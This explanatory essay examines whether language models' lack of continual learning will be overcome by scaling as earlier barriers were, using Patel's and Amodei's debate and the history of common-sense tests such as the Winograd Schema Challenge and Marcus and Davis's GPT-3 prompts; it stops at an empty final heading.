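# The argument that continual learning will yield to scaling, as earlier AI barriers did

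## The continual learning objection and the reply from past barriers

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. These models stop learning when companies release them, and since 2025 researchers have argued about how much that matters. The models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience throughout use without losing earlier skills. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI cannot take over whole jobs without it. If he is right, artificial general intelligence (AGI, here AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do for pay) is further off than many in the industry expect. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has responded by pointing out that critics have said before that models lacked something essential,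 and that models gained several of those missing abilities once they had enough computing power.

### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the output becomes useful. What the model has learned is stored in these weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 magazine explainer from Transformer, describes learning as what happens when a model updates its weights.

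Developers begin with pre-training. The model predicts each next token (word piece) in trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet, and training adjusts its weights toward the right answer. It picks up whatever helps it predict, including grammar and history, without being taught them as subjects. The breadth of the text matters as well as the quantity. In a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei recalled that OpenAI's early model GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of writing. Skill in one area began to carry over to others only with its successor GPT-2, which learned from a wide range of web pages.

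Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can produce the score by checking answers and running tests on code. For vaguer qualities, such as helpfulness, developers base the score on people's judgements of the model's answers. Pre-training alone produces a system that continues text plausibly, and RL adds practice at reaching a goal, which includes working through long problems and abandoning bad approaches. Amodei told Patel that results on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of RL training time, so each tenfold increase in training brings roughly the same further gain. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements increasingly come from refinements made after the initial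 training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Once the company releases the model, its weights stay fixed, whatever users tell it. The company may collect users' feedback and train a new version on it, but that happens separately, and the new version is tested before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* states, "When users are talking to the model, it isn't learning." Companies freeze the weights partly because a network trained on something new tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and partly because malicious users could teach whatever they liked to a model that updated on every conversation.

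A released model can still use new information in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. Several models now have windows of one to two million tokens, and a million tokens is more than most people read in a week. Within that window, a model can get better at a task from examples or instructions while its weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. Amodei gave Patel an early example in which a model is shown a list of house prices and floor areas and continues the pattern, in effect fitting a line through data it has never seen. OpenAI demonstrated the ability at scale with GPT-3 in 2020. But the text is gone when the session closes, and the next session starts from the same weights. Products that seem to remember a user keep notes in a separate database and paste them back into the window as text.

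Models still normally run with frozen weights in late 2026, though researchers are working to change that. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, describes a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a model with 27 billion weights that can alter some of them itself. In the test, the model had to repair an error in a broken version of itself, and larger models did this better. Repairing a broken network is a much narrower feat than learning a job over six months, but it does show a model usefully changing its own weights, which a model with frozen weights can't do.

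### Patel's objection

Patel formed his view by trying to delegate his own work to LLMs. In a June 2025 essay, he reported spending more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools for his podcast (Patel, 2025). He wanted the models to clean up automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting, and sometimes write an essay with him passage by passage. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as both input and output, which suit a language model about as well as any work does, and he rated the results five out of ten.

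His complaint was that "LLMs don't get better over time the way a human would", not that they start out weak, as new employees often do too. He also objected that a user has no way to give high-level feedback that sticks. In his experience, rewording the standing instructions produces nothing close to the improvement an employee shows. His human editors had become extremely good without anyone designing a training programme for each part of their work. They noticed small things, thought about what he and the audience liked, and changed how they worked. On this view, people are valuable mainly because they build up context and examine their own failures, and only secondarily because of their raw intelligence.

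Patel saw that models do learn something within a session. When he co-wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good. The model lost all of that understanding when the session ended. To preserve it, a model can summarise what it has learned and carry the summary forward, as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code does when a session grows long. Patel found this brittle even in programming, where most of what matters is already text. Claude Code would undo an optimisation he and the model had worked hard for because the summary left out the reason for it. He compared the method to teaching the saxophone through written notes passed from one beginner to the next.

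He also did not accept further RL training as a substitute, because someone has to build a practice environment with a scoring rule for each skill. He could imagine a smarter model building such environments for itself from loose feedback, but thought this sounded very hard. He allowed that models might automate many subtasks passably, but argued that their inability to build up context would "make it impossible to have them operate as actual employees at your firm". He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

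Patel expected models to learn on the job eventually, but he saw no obvious way to fit such learning into the current kind of model within a few years, so his forecasts ran later than those of many people he interviewed. In a follow-up essay that December, Patel (2025) pointed to the laboratories' spending on RL environments, which a supply chain of companies now builds to teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that teaching these skills in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

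Part of this argument is hasty. When Patel put a version of it to Amodei, Amodei replied that RL environments serve the same purpose as varied text in pre-training, which is to provide enough variety for the model to generalise to skills it wasn't trained on. If models do generalise this way, the spending on these environments is consistent with short timelines. In a comment on Patel's June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned the contrast between RL and human learning. He suggested that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to an RL update. Current models are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples per lesson, but he considered both to be differences of degree that were shrinking.

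Even so, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the gap on Patel's podcast later in 2025, as Transformer reported. Patel had not changed his mind after a year of much stronger models. In August 2026, he still argued in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AI cannot do whole jobs as competently as people while it has to write itself text files from one session to the next, and he still described continual learning as yet to come.

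### Amodei's reply

Amodei first made the historical argument within weeks of Patel's June essay. In July 2025, the host of the Big Technology Podcast read him Patel's complaint and asked for his response (The Singju Post, 2025). Amodei replied that AI researchers keep running into what feels like a fundamental obstacle. Two years earlier the obstacle had been reasoning, which "turned out just to be RL" (reinforcement learning), meaning training the model with rewards and letting it write down its working. He saw some evidence, which he did not describe, that continual learning was a similar problem and "will fall to scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things".

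The better-known version dates from February 2026. Patel asked why, once continual learning was solved, people would not discover another piece of human intelligence that models lacked. Amodei answered that machine learning has a history of supposed barriers that "end up kind of dissolving within the big blob of compute". As an example, he said people had asked how a model could keep track of nouns and verbs. They had also claimed that models could handle syntax (how words are arranged) but not semantics (what they mean), and that what looked like understanding was only statistical correlation. He added that people had said models could not reason, and then models turned out to be very good at code and mathematics.

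Amodei did not claim that every barrier falls. "Some of them are real," he said, naming the need for data, and he allowed that continual learning might be real too. He recalled a few phrases but did not count the barriers that fell or those that didn't, and he runs a company whose business depends on the trend continuing. He also knows more than most people about what the newest models can do, so his remark is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, but much weaker than a count of past barriers would be.

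The phrase "big blob of compute" comes from a memo Amodei wrote in 2017, which lists seven things that matter: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. The blob therefore includes data, which he named as a real barrier, and the choice of training objective, which is where RL comes in. So a barrier can "dissolve" in Amodei's sense even if someone had to find the right data or objective first.

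### Unneeded, or needed and nearly solved

Amodei makes two claims about continual learning, and he moves between them quickly enough that they are easy to run together.

One is that AI may never need continual learning, which he told Patel "might not be a barrier at all". Training on varied material already gives models wider knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning gives them something like on-the-job learning, though "a little weaker and a little short term". Together these might be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a large population of AI systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners. He was not sure, but he expected them to get a large part of the way there. Speaking to the columnist Ross Douthat the same month, he said he was skeptical that continual learning is needed, and raised the possibility of leaving it out on purpose, since a model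 with fixed weights is easier to keep safe.

Patel tested this claim with his own trade by asking when an AI would have the skill that a video editor has after six months with him. Amodei's answer involved no change of weights. The system would watch the earlier interviews, read what people wrote about them online, study past edits, question Patel and his staff, and then do the job. He pointed to programming, where he rarely heard users complain that the model hadn't spent a year at the company, because it reads the code and catches up. Patel objected that programming is a special case because the code base is a written memory of the work, and few other jobs have one. Amodei took that as a concession, because if reading the code is enough, then what looked like six months of learning was information that fits in a context window. Both have a point, and their disagreement is about how much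 of an ordinary job could be written down.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar argument in his newsletter Interconnects in 2025, calling continual learning as Patel describes it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He said that hardly anyone has gathered the full record of their work into a form a model can read. He used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to estimate that everything published in the newsletter came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing context window, but he had never tried giving it all to a model.

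Amodei's other claim is that if AI does need continual learning, researchers will probably supply it soon. He told Patel there was "a good chance" of solving it within a year or two. He mentioned a longer context window, which he regards as an engineering problem. The July 2025 transcript from The Singju Post has a more ambitious idea with two loops, in which the model learns within each episode of work and a slower process updates its weights across episodes. Only the two loops would give Patel what he is asking for, since a longer window leaves the weights frozen and so amounts to Amodei's first claim again.

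The two claims need different evidence. The first depends on whether models with frozen weights can hold down whole jobs, so a breakthrough in training methods would not confirm it. The second is a forecast about research. Amodei has used the same history to support both. In July 2025 he used it to predict that the problem would be overcome, and in February 2026 to suggest that it might never have been a problem.

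### The argument in steps

Amodei gives the historical argument in a few sentences of conversation and leaves most of its joints unstated. Written out for the second claim, where it has the most work to do, it is an inference from a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way:

1. Earlier barriers fell: critics said that current methods lacked some ability needed for general intelligence, and models then acquired it. *Did models acquire those abilities fully, or only well enough to pass the tests people had set?*
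2. They fell to scaling (more computing power, more data and larger models on the same basic recipe) or to modest tweaks, meaning changes of prompting, training or tooling that keep the underlying type of model. *How large can a change be before it stops counting as a tweak, and on which side does RL fall?*
3. Continual learning belongs with them, in the same reference class of past cases. *Is a model that changes its weights during use one more ability of the same kind, or a different kind of system?*
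4. So continual learning will probably fall soon too, and its absence does not justify long timelines to AGI. *Does the record include the barriers that held, and does it say anything about how long the next one will take?*

The last step contains two conclusions, and the second can hold even if the first is false. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that even someone who thinks AGI needs an advance as large as the language model should give it a 25 percent chance of arriving within about three years. So a reader could reject the second and third premises and still have no good reason to feel sure that AGI is far away.

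## What it means to say that scaling removed a barrier

Whether scaling removed past barriers depends on what the critics had claimed and what counts as scaling. People on both sides are imprecise about these two things.

### Four claims about a missing ability

Take an invented case. A critic complains that language models can't notice their own mistakes. She might mean any of these:

1. Today's models can't do it.
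2. AGI needs it.
3. It is all that is missing, so today's models plus this ability would be AGI.
4. Current methods can't produce it, however far developers scale them.

Suppose a university group trains a small model by ordinary methods, and the model catches its own errors about as well as a careful person does. If the critic meant that current methods couldn't produce this ability, she was wrong. But the models that companies have released still lack it, so a complaint about today's models is still correct. The experiment doesn't show whether AGI needs the ability. It also doesn't show whether the ability would be enough for AGI, because the small model lacks too many other abilities.

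The critics in Amodei's history usually made a missing-ingredient claim, which combines three claims: models lack an ability, AGI needs it, and scaling won't supply it. Patel's position on continual learning is milder, since he expects models to get it eventually. When he asked Amodei about further gaps, he was doubting that continual learning is the only thing missing. In the same conversation, Patel tried out the much harsher thought that the laboratories are "scaling the wrong thing", which comes close to saying that current methods will never succeed.

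The barriers that have fallen were mostly claims about what current methods couldn't do. When models learned to reason, that disproved the claim that they never would, but not the claim that AGI needs reasoning. So the history can support a forecast that continual learning will arrive, but it gives much less support to Amodei's other suggestion, that AI can manage without it.

### Five ways a barrier can disappear

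The critic's barrier could go away in several ways, and some of them leave her looking rather good.

In the simplest case of scaling removing a barrier, a company trains its next model on the same recipe with twenty times the computing power, and the new model can detect its own mistakes even though nobody designed anything for that purpose. Anyone who had said that scaling wouldn't help was plainly wrong.

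Or the company makes a modest change, such as telling the existing model to reread each answer before giving it, or training it for another week on examples of corrected errors. The critic was wrong if she said that this type of model can't notice mistakes, but she may have been right if she said only that making it bigger wouldn't be enough.

Perhaps neither works, and models keep missing their errors until researchers build a different kind of system, with a separate part that learns from each outcome how much to trust the rest. In that case, a new method would have removed the barrier, as the critic said would be necessary. Anyone who added this case to a list of fallen barriers would be counting the critic's correct prediction as wrong.

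Programmers might also work around a model's failure to notice its mistakes by running all of its code through automatic tests. The model would be no better at noticing mistakes, but the work would get done, which would be some evidence that programming never required that ability.

Finally, someone might publish a weaker test that models pass by flagging the misspelt words in their own answers. Newspapers could then report that AI can now check itself, but the result would not weaken the critic's complaint.

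Some cases are hard to classify. Giving a model a calculator is a modest change to the product, but it is also a way around the barrier, because the model itself still can't do the sum. The right description depends on whether the critic meant the model or the whole product.

Amodei's ideas about continual learning span these categories. Reading a company's code is a way around the barrier, a longer context window is a tweak, and his two learning loops are closest to a new method. When Patel asked him whether robotics depends on human-like learning, he said that the skill could come from continual learning, from training in many simulated environments, or from learning within the context window. "It doesn't actually matter which way," he said. The route doesn't matter for predicting what AI will be able to do, but it matters a good deal for deciding which past critics were wrong.

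He is more careful than many about weak definitions. He had predicted that models would write 90 percent of lines of code within three to six months, and told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic. But he called it "a very weak criterion", because writing the lines is only part of a software engineer's job. He places doing 90 percent of the whole job, including setting up computers and testing features, further along his scale, and a 90 percent fall in demand for engineers further still.

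### The Big Blob of Compute, the Bitter Lesson and unhobbling

In his "big blob of compute" memo, Amodei argues that clever new methods matter little compared with a few basic inputs, chiefly computing power, data and a suitable training objective. He has listed the seven inputs from memory at least twice, and the lists differ. In 2023, in Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he left out the length of training, included the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights) and "symmetries", and said that he had forgotten one item. He never meant the number seven to be exact ("There could be nine, there could be five").

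Symmetries, the idea that a network's design has to suit its data, are the hardest item to classify as either scale or invention. A convolutional network, a type used for images, can recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Older language networks called LSTMs read text in order but couldn't look back over all of it, so on Amodei's account more computing power couldn't improve them as it otherwise would. The transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, can look back. Patel asked whether counting such a large invention as "scaling" hides the contribution of better algorithms. He then suggested that, on Amodei's view, new designs mostly remove limits that older ones had imposed, and Amodei broadly agreed. On that view, even the transformer isn't a counterexample to the hypothesis.

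Amodei considers his hypothesis basically the same as the one Richard Sutton presented in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation beat methods with human knowledge built in. In 1997, a machine that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In each case, Sutton argues, built-in knowledge helped at first and later held progress back. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without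 limit as computation grows.

The methods that won in Sutton's examples were once new, and someone had to invent them. His lesson tells researchers to look for general methods that can use a great deal of computation. It doesn't follow that they have already found the right one, and Sutton himself is a critic of LLMs. He also lists symmetries among the things designers should not build in, although he accepts that modern vision systems rely on a few. Amodei's 2023 list of requirements includes the right symmetries, so the two hypotheses aren't quite the same.

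Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, added a third idea in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He divided the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into three parts. Developers used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, and better algorithms made each unit of it perhaps ten to a hundred times more effective. He called the third part "unhobbling", meaning simple fixes that release abilities the usual way of running a model keeps hidden. He compared a model without such fixes to a person who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. One fix was to let the model work step by step. Others were training on human feedback, access to tools, longer context windows, and scaffolding, which is software that has models plan, attempt and criticise a piece of work in turn.

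His best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. On METR's set of tasks for AI agents, the GPT-4 base model scored 5 percent. The version that OpenAI first released scored 20 percent, and better training after the initial stage, tools and scaffolding raised the score to nearly 40 percent. Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4, but the comparison is still useful because the base model was the same throughout. The base model had some ability that it wasn't using, but it is harder to say how much, because the extra training also changed the weights and may have taught the model new abilities as well as bringing out existing ones.

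In 2024 Aschenbrenner listed the lack of long-term memory and the inability to use a computer among the remaining hobbles on AI models. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee five minutes into the job, and thought a very long context window might be enough to bring it up to speed. Computer use has since improved greatly. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months. Memory has changed less, since models still rely on written notes between sessions. Calling the lack of memory a hobble also assumes that models can already learn a job, because a simple fix can release only an ability the model already has. Critics and supporters of the argument disagree about whether a model with frozen weights has that ability.

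### Whether anything fails to count as scaling

Taken together, these ideas make it hard to think of an advance that wouldn't count as scaling. New objectives are part of the blob, new designs remove obstructions from it, and tools release abilities the model already had. The optimist can credit scaling if a barrier falls after any of these advances, and can otherwise say that perhaps nobody has found the obstruction yet.

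Amodei gave an example of the problem in 2023, when Patel asked how he would explain it if scaling stopped working before models reached human level. Amodei said that if a much bigger model turned out no better and other designs didn't help, he would suspect the next-word objective and turn to some form of RL. This is a sensible research plan but a weak test of the hypothesis, because the objective is also on his list, so if increasing size had failed, he would only have moved to another item.

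Bruce Rushing and Javier Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two versions of the hypothesis. In the weak version, a model's error on text or images it hasn't seen falls as a power law of the computing power used in training:

error = *a* × compute^*k*

Here *a* is a constant, and they report values of *k* between −0.07 and −0.35 for different tasks. Ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 15 percent when *k* is −0.07, and by about 55 percent when it is −0.35. Anyone can test this claim, and it would be false if the error stopped falling as computing power grew. In the strong version, new abilities appear unpredictably as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute this version, because its supporters don't specify which abilities will appear or when. If an ability hasn't appeared, supporters can always say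 that it might appear in a larger model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin propose naming the abilities in advance.

Amodei had conceded to Patel the year before that although average error is extremely predictable, "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict". Continual learning is a specific ability, so no scaling curve predicts when models will gain it.

The alternative is to count only size as scaling. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, tweeted "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What game over for the latest paradigm*, took this to mean that AGI might come from larger scale with no fundamental innovation, and called the idea "scaling-über-alles". In February 2025 he judged, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, that pure scaling, meaning more data and more chips, had failed to produce AGI. If only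 size counts, scaling removed far fewer barriers, because RL, tools and human feedback are excluded.

Marcus also thinks the industry has been switching the meaning of "scaling". In November 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of a "new scaling law" for the computing power a model uses while it answers. Marcus objected in *A new AI scaling law shell game* that the original laws predicted performance from data, parameters and computing power. He has a point about the laws, but the charge applies less well to Amodei, who had publicly included the objective on his list in 2023, with RL as an example, before companies released models trained to reason at length. His hypothesis was already broad enough to cover those models, which also makes each success weaker evidence for it.

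A barrier would still count against even the broad version if it fell only after researchers wrote human knowledge into the system, as the chess programmers tried to do, or if no change of objective or design within the present approach could remove it. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, raises the second possibility. It suggests that abstraction might need an entirely different architecture, in which case existing models would level off whatever developers did.

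Gwern also distinguishes two views of scaling, which is more useful than separating size from everything else. Some people think developers already have a design that only needs to grow. Others think developers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece and then scale each one, a view Gwern attributed to DeepMind at the time. Either group could credit scaling after a success, but their forecasts for continual learning are quite different, because on the second view someone may first have to invent an algorithm for it.

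An optimist can reply that the forecast doesn't depend on whether the eventual fix is called scaling. *Scaling laws and likely limits to AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers will probably reach their goals even if the gains come from outside the scaling laws they started with. It gives step-by-step prompting and synthetic training data as examples. On this view, to expect continual learning soon, one needs to believe only that the same research programme, built on large trained networks and growing computing power, will keep producing fixes quickly.

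This is a good reply, but it replaces a claim about scale with a claim about the speed of invention, which needs its own evidence. Aschenbrenner writes that individual discoveries look random but the long-run trend is a straight line. His best data for this come from image recognition, where the computing power needed to reach a given score fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2021. Those data show how quickly an existing ability came to need less computing power. Gaining a missing ability is closer to what he calls unhobbling, which he admits is the hardest part of progress to quantify. The better evidence for how quickly AI gains missing abilities is how long it took to remove earlier barriers and what that required.

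### Four questions for each past barrier

Common sense, learning from few examples and multi-step reasoning are the main cases in the record, and the same questions apply to each.

In judging whether scaling removed a barrier, the wording of the original claim that the barrier existed matters as much as its date, because "models can't do this yet" and "this approach will never do it" are proven false under different conditions.

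Establishing when a barrier fell requires a particular result on a particular test. The dates when the barrier arose and fell show how long it lasted, which one needs to know to make a forecast about continual learning.

A barrier may be removed by greater size, a tweak, a new method, a workaround or an easier test, and often by a mixture of these. If RL or a new design helped remove a barrier, an account of it should credit that method by name, so that readers who define scaling differently can count for themselves how many barriers scaling removed.

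What remains? A model can pass the test that critics proposed and still fail at much of what they had in mind.

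## Common sense

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of things and people that adults share. For example, large objects don't fit inside small ones, dead cows stay dead, and lawyers don't wear bathing suits to court. For decades many AI researchers expected machines to need a system built specially for it, typically a store of facts written in logic and a program that reasoned over them. People rarely state such facts, so a program that learned from text seemed unlikely to pick them up. People also apply them to new situations, which seemed to take more than matching patterns of words.

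### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common-sense knowledge, the Winograd Schema Challenge. He published a fuller account with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two and contain a pronoun that could refer to either of two things. The most famous begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too" and ends with either "large" or "small".

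If the last word is "large", "it" means the trophy, and if the last word is "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine which, because either object could be large or small. A reader has to know that one object fits inside another only if it is smaller than the space available. A large suitcase wouldn't explain why the trophy doesn't fit, so in the first sentence "it" has to be the trophy. People work this out without noticing that the pronoun was ambiguous. Davis later wrote out this reasoning in formal logic, and it is fairly complicated, especially the meaning of "too".

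Because the questions come in pairs, a program that always chooses the nearest noun gets one question in each pair right and the other wrong. If the examiner picks one from each pair at random, the program will score 50 percent on average, the same as guessing, while people score around 95 percent. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could answer from word associations, such as one about a racecar and a school bus in which "it" was going either "fast" or "slow".

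Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that in 2011 it seemed reasonable to assume any AI able to answer the challenge's questions would have to draw on commonsense knowledge. This assumption was about what the test measures, and was weaker than a claim that learning from text would never be enough. But programs were scoring little better than 50 percent, and the reasoning looked far beyond the technology of the time.

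### From guessing to 90 percent

The Winograd Schema Challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Most of the six entries contained hand-written knowledge that covered the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. The best entry, a neural network, scored 58 percent on 60 pronoun questions. In 2018, the first system to beat chance on the original collection scored 57.1 percent, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

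Language models then solved the test within about a year. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5 percent by further training a pre-trained model on pronoun problems. That November a team led by Keisuke Sakaguchi reached 90.1 percent on the same 273 sentences. Kocijan was a graduate student at the time, and in 2011 the researcher Ed Hovy had told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge.

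Sakaguchi's team didn't think such models had common sense, so they built a harder test called WinoGrande. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes the method. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 problems, and the team converted each one into numbers with a language model. They then trained many simple classifiers on those numbers and discarded problems that more than three quarters of the classifiers answered correctly, because a crude statistical cue probably revealed the answer. This left 12,282 problems. People scored 94 percent on WinoGrande, and the best model initially scored 79.1 percent.

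Models soon scored well on WinoGrande too. Kocijan and colleagues report a best score of 91.2 percent in their 2022 survey. Among general-purpose models, *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 83.7 percent for Google's Gemma 2 and 87.5 percent for GPT-4, which saw a few worked examples first. It also lists scores for Meta's Llama 2 models, which offer a fairly clean test of size because they share a recipe. The version with 7 billion weights scored 69.2 percent, and the one with 70 billion scored 80.2 percent. Differences among the other scores reflect data and training as well as size.

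### What a passing score meant

Davis, Morgenstern and Gary Marcus, who had all promoted the challenge or tests like it, helped write the survey that declared it defeated. They concluded that people found the challenge natural and examiners found it easy to mark, but that it was not an adequate test of common sense.

Part of their case concerns flawed questions. Other researchers found that simple word associations could settle 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the owner must get "it" repaired or removed, and people usually repair roofs. These sentences can't explain much of the 2019 result, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57 percent. A 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and colleagues is more damaging. When they tightened the scoring and corrected for cues in the test and the training data, the models' scores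 fell significantly. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that this study covered only systems trained on labelled examples and doesn't apply to the later successes of models that learned without them.

Kocijan and colleagues' larger doubt is whether a model can use the same knowledge in other tasks. People use the same facts about fitting one thing inside another to resolve a pronoun, plan how to load a container or follow a video of someone packing. A model trained to resolve pronouns might be able to do only the first. They say it was a mistake to assume that a machine must solve the problem the way people do.

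This is a fair doubt about the 2019 systems, which were specialists. It was raised after the models had passed, so it can look like moving the goalposts, but at least one person had raised it in advance. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter predicted in an email to Davis that the challenge would inspire clever brute-force techniques that solved it "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever".

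### The prompts that broke GPT-3

Marcus and Davis also ran a more open-ended test, in which they gave a model the beginning of a story to continue. In one story, someone with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, about a lawyer with stained trousers, GPT-3 had the lawyer decide to wear a bathing suit to court. They concluded in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020, that GPT-3 had a poor grasp of reality.

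Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, released all 157 tests, which used about 80 prompts. They judged 71 continuations successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. They warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless", because they had written the prompts to be difficult and dropped any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 handled well.

After similar tests on GPT-2 in January 2020, Marcus wrote that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. He concluded from such failures that these models lacked an internal model of the world and that more text wouldn't give them one.

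*My Bet* reports what happened in June 2022 when Scott Alexander gave some of the failed prompts to OpenAI's latest version of GPT-3. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the new model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marked. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, it got four right, and he gave it half a mark for the lawyer prompt. For each of the GPT-2 prompts, he also tried a similar example to check that OpenAI hadn't simply patched the published ones. He advised anyone unimpressed by an AI to wait a year or two, a short version of the base-rate argument that Amodei applied to continual learning three years later.

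In response, Davis and Marcus (2022) ran a better experiment in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. They reran the whole set of prompts on the new version of GPT-3, including those the old version had passed.

| Version of GPT-3 | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| June 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Alexander had picked only questions that the older version had failed, so his test could show improvement but not that some answers had got worse. Told that six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-3 correctly counted seven in 2020 but wrongly counted five in 2022. With only 80 prompts, a rise from 45 to 50 percent could easily be chance. However, Davis and Marcus marked strictly. They failed one answer about a missing soup spoon only because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. They agreed that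 the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander reported that a five-year-old scored 73 percent on Marcus's questions, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3.

The doubt about Alexander's small sample mattered less after March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that the model answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post correctly.

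By then critics were also objecting that famous examples end up in the training data. Marcus had raised the possibility in *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022), noting that OpenAI keeps its training data secret. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, gave some grounds for suspicion. It describes a question about a meaningless correlation that had once produced all kinds of nonsense. When the post's author tried it again, GPT-3 gave the same sensible sentence every time.

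Readers argued over this in the comments on the GPT-4 post. One strongly suspected that OpenAI had deliberately trained on Marcus's prompts. Another had reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. A third pointed out that the published articles contained GPT-3's wrong answers and no better ones, so a model that copied them would repeat the mistakes. The last two are decent replies, but a couple of reworded prompts is weak evidence.

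Marcus also replied that new failures were easy to find, whether or not the old ones had been fixed. Davis had just asked GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again, and GPT-3's reasoning led to the answer "nine months." Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many such errors in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to succeed.

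### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more specific prediction in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Everyone knows that when someone pushes a table, an object sitting on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however large it became.

In his view, babies acquire such knowledge mostly by watching the world, and AI systems "don't have as much common sense as a house cat". Two years later, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a child has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes by the age of four. He compared that with 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, a fiftieth as much, which would take a person 170,000 years to read.

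A model might learn from text what happens to objects on tables, even if LeCun is right that nobody writes it down. Many stories make sense only if things rest on other things and move with them, and learning this pattern helps a model predict the next word in those stories. GPT-3, which was trained only on text, handled some problems similar to LeCun's example when Davis and Marcus tested it in June 2022. In its answers, it moved a sack of potatoes that lay on top of the flour, and turned a dining table sideways when the table was wider than the doorway. Its grasp of physics was patchy, but LeCun had predicted that text would teach a model nothing of this kind. Today's leading models also train on images, so their successes are weaker evidence about text alone. Written questions also don't test whether a machine could find its way around a kitchen as well as a cat does.

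### Humanity's First Exam

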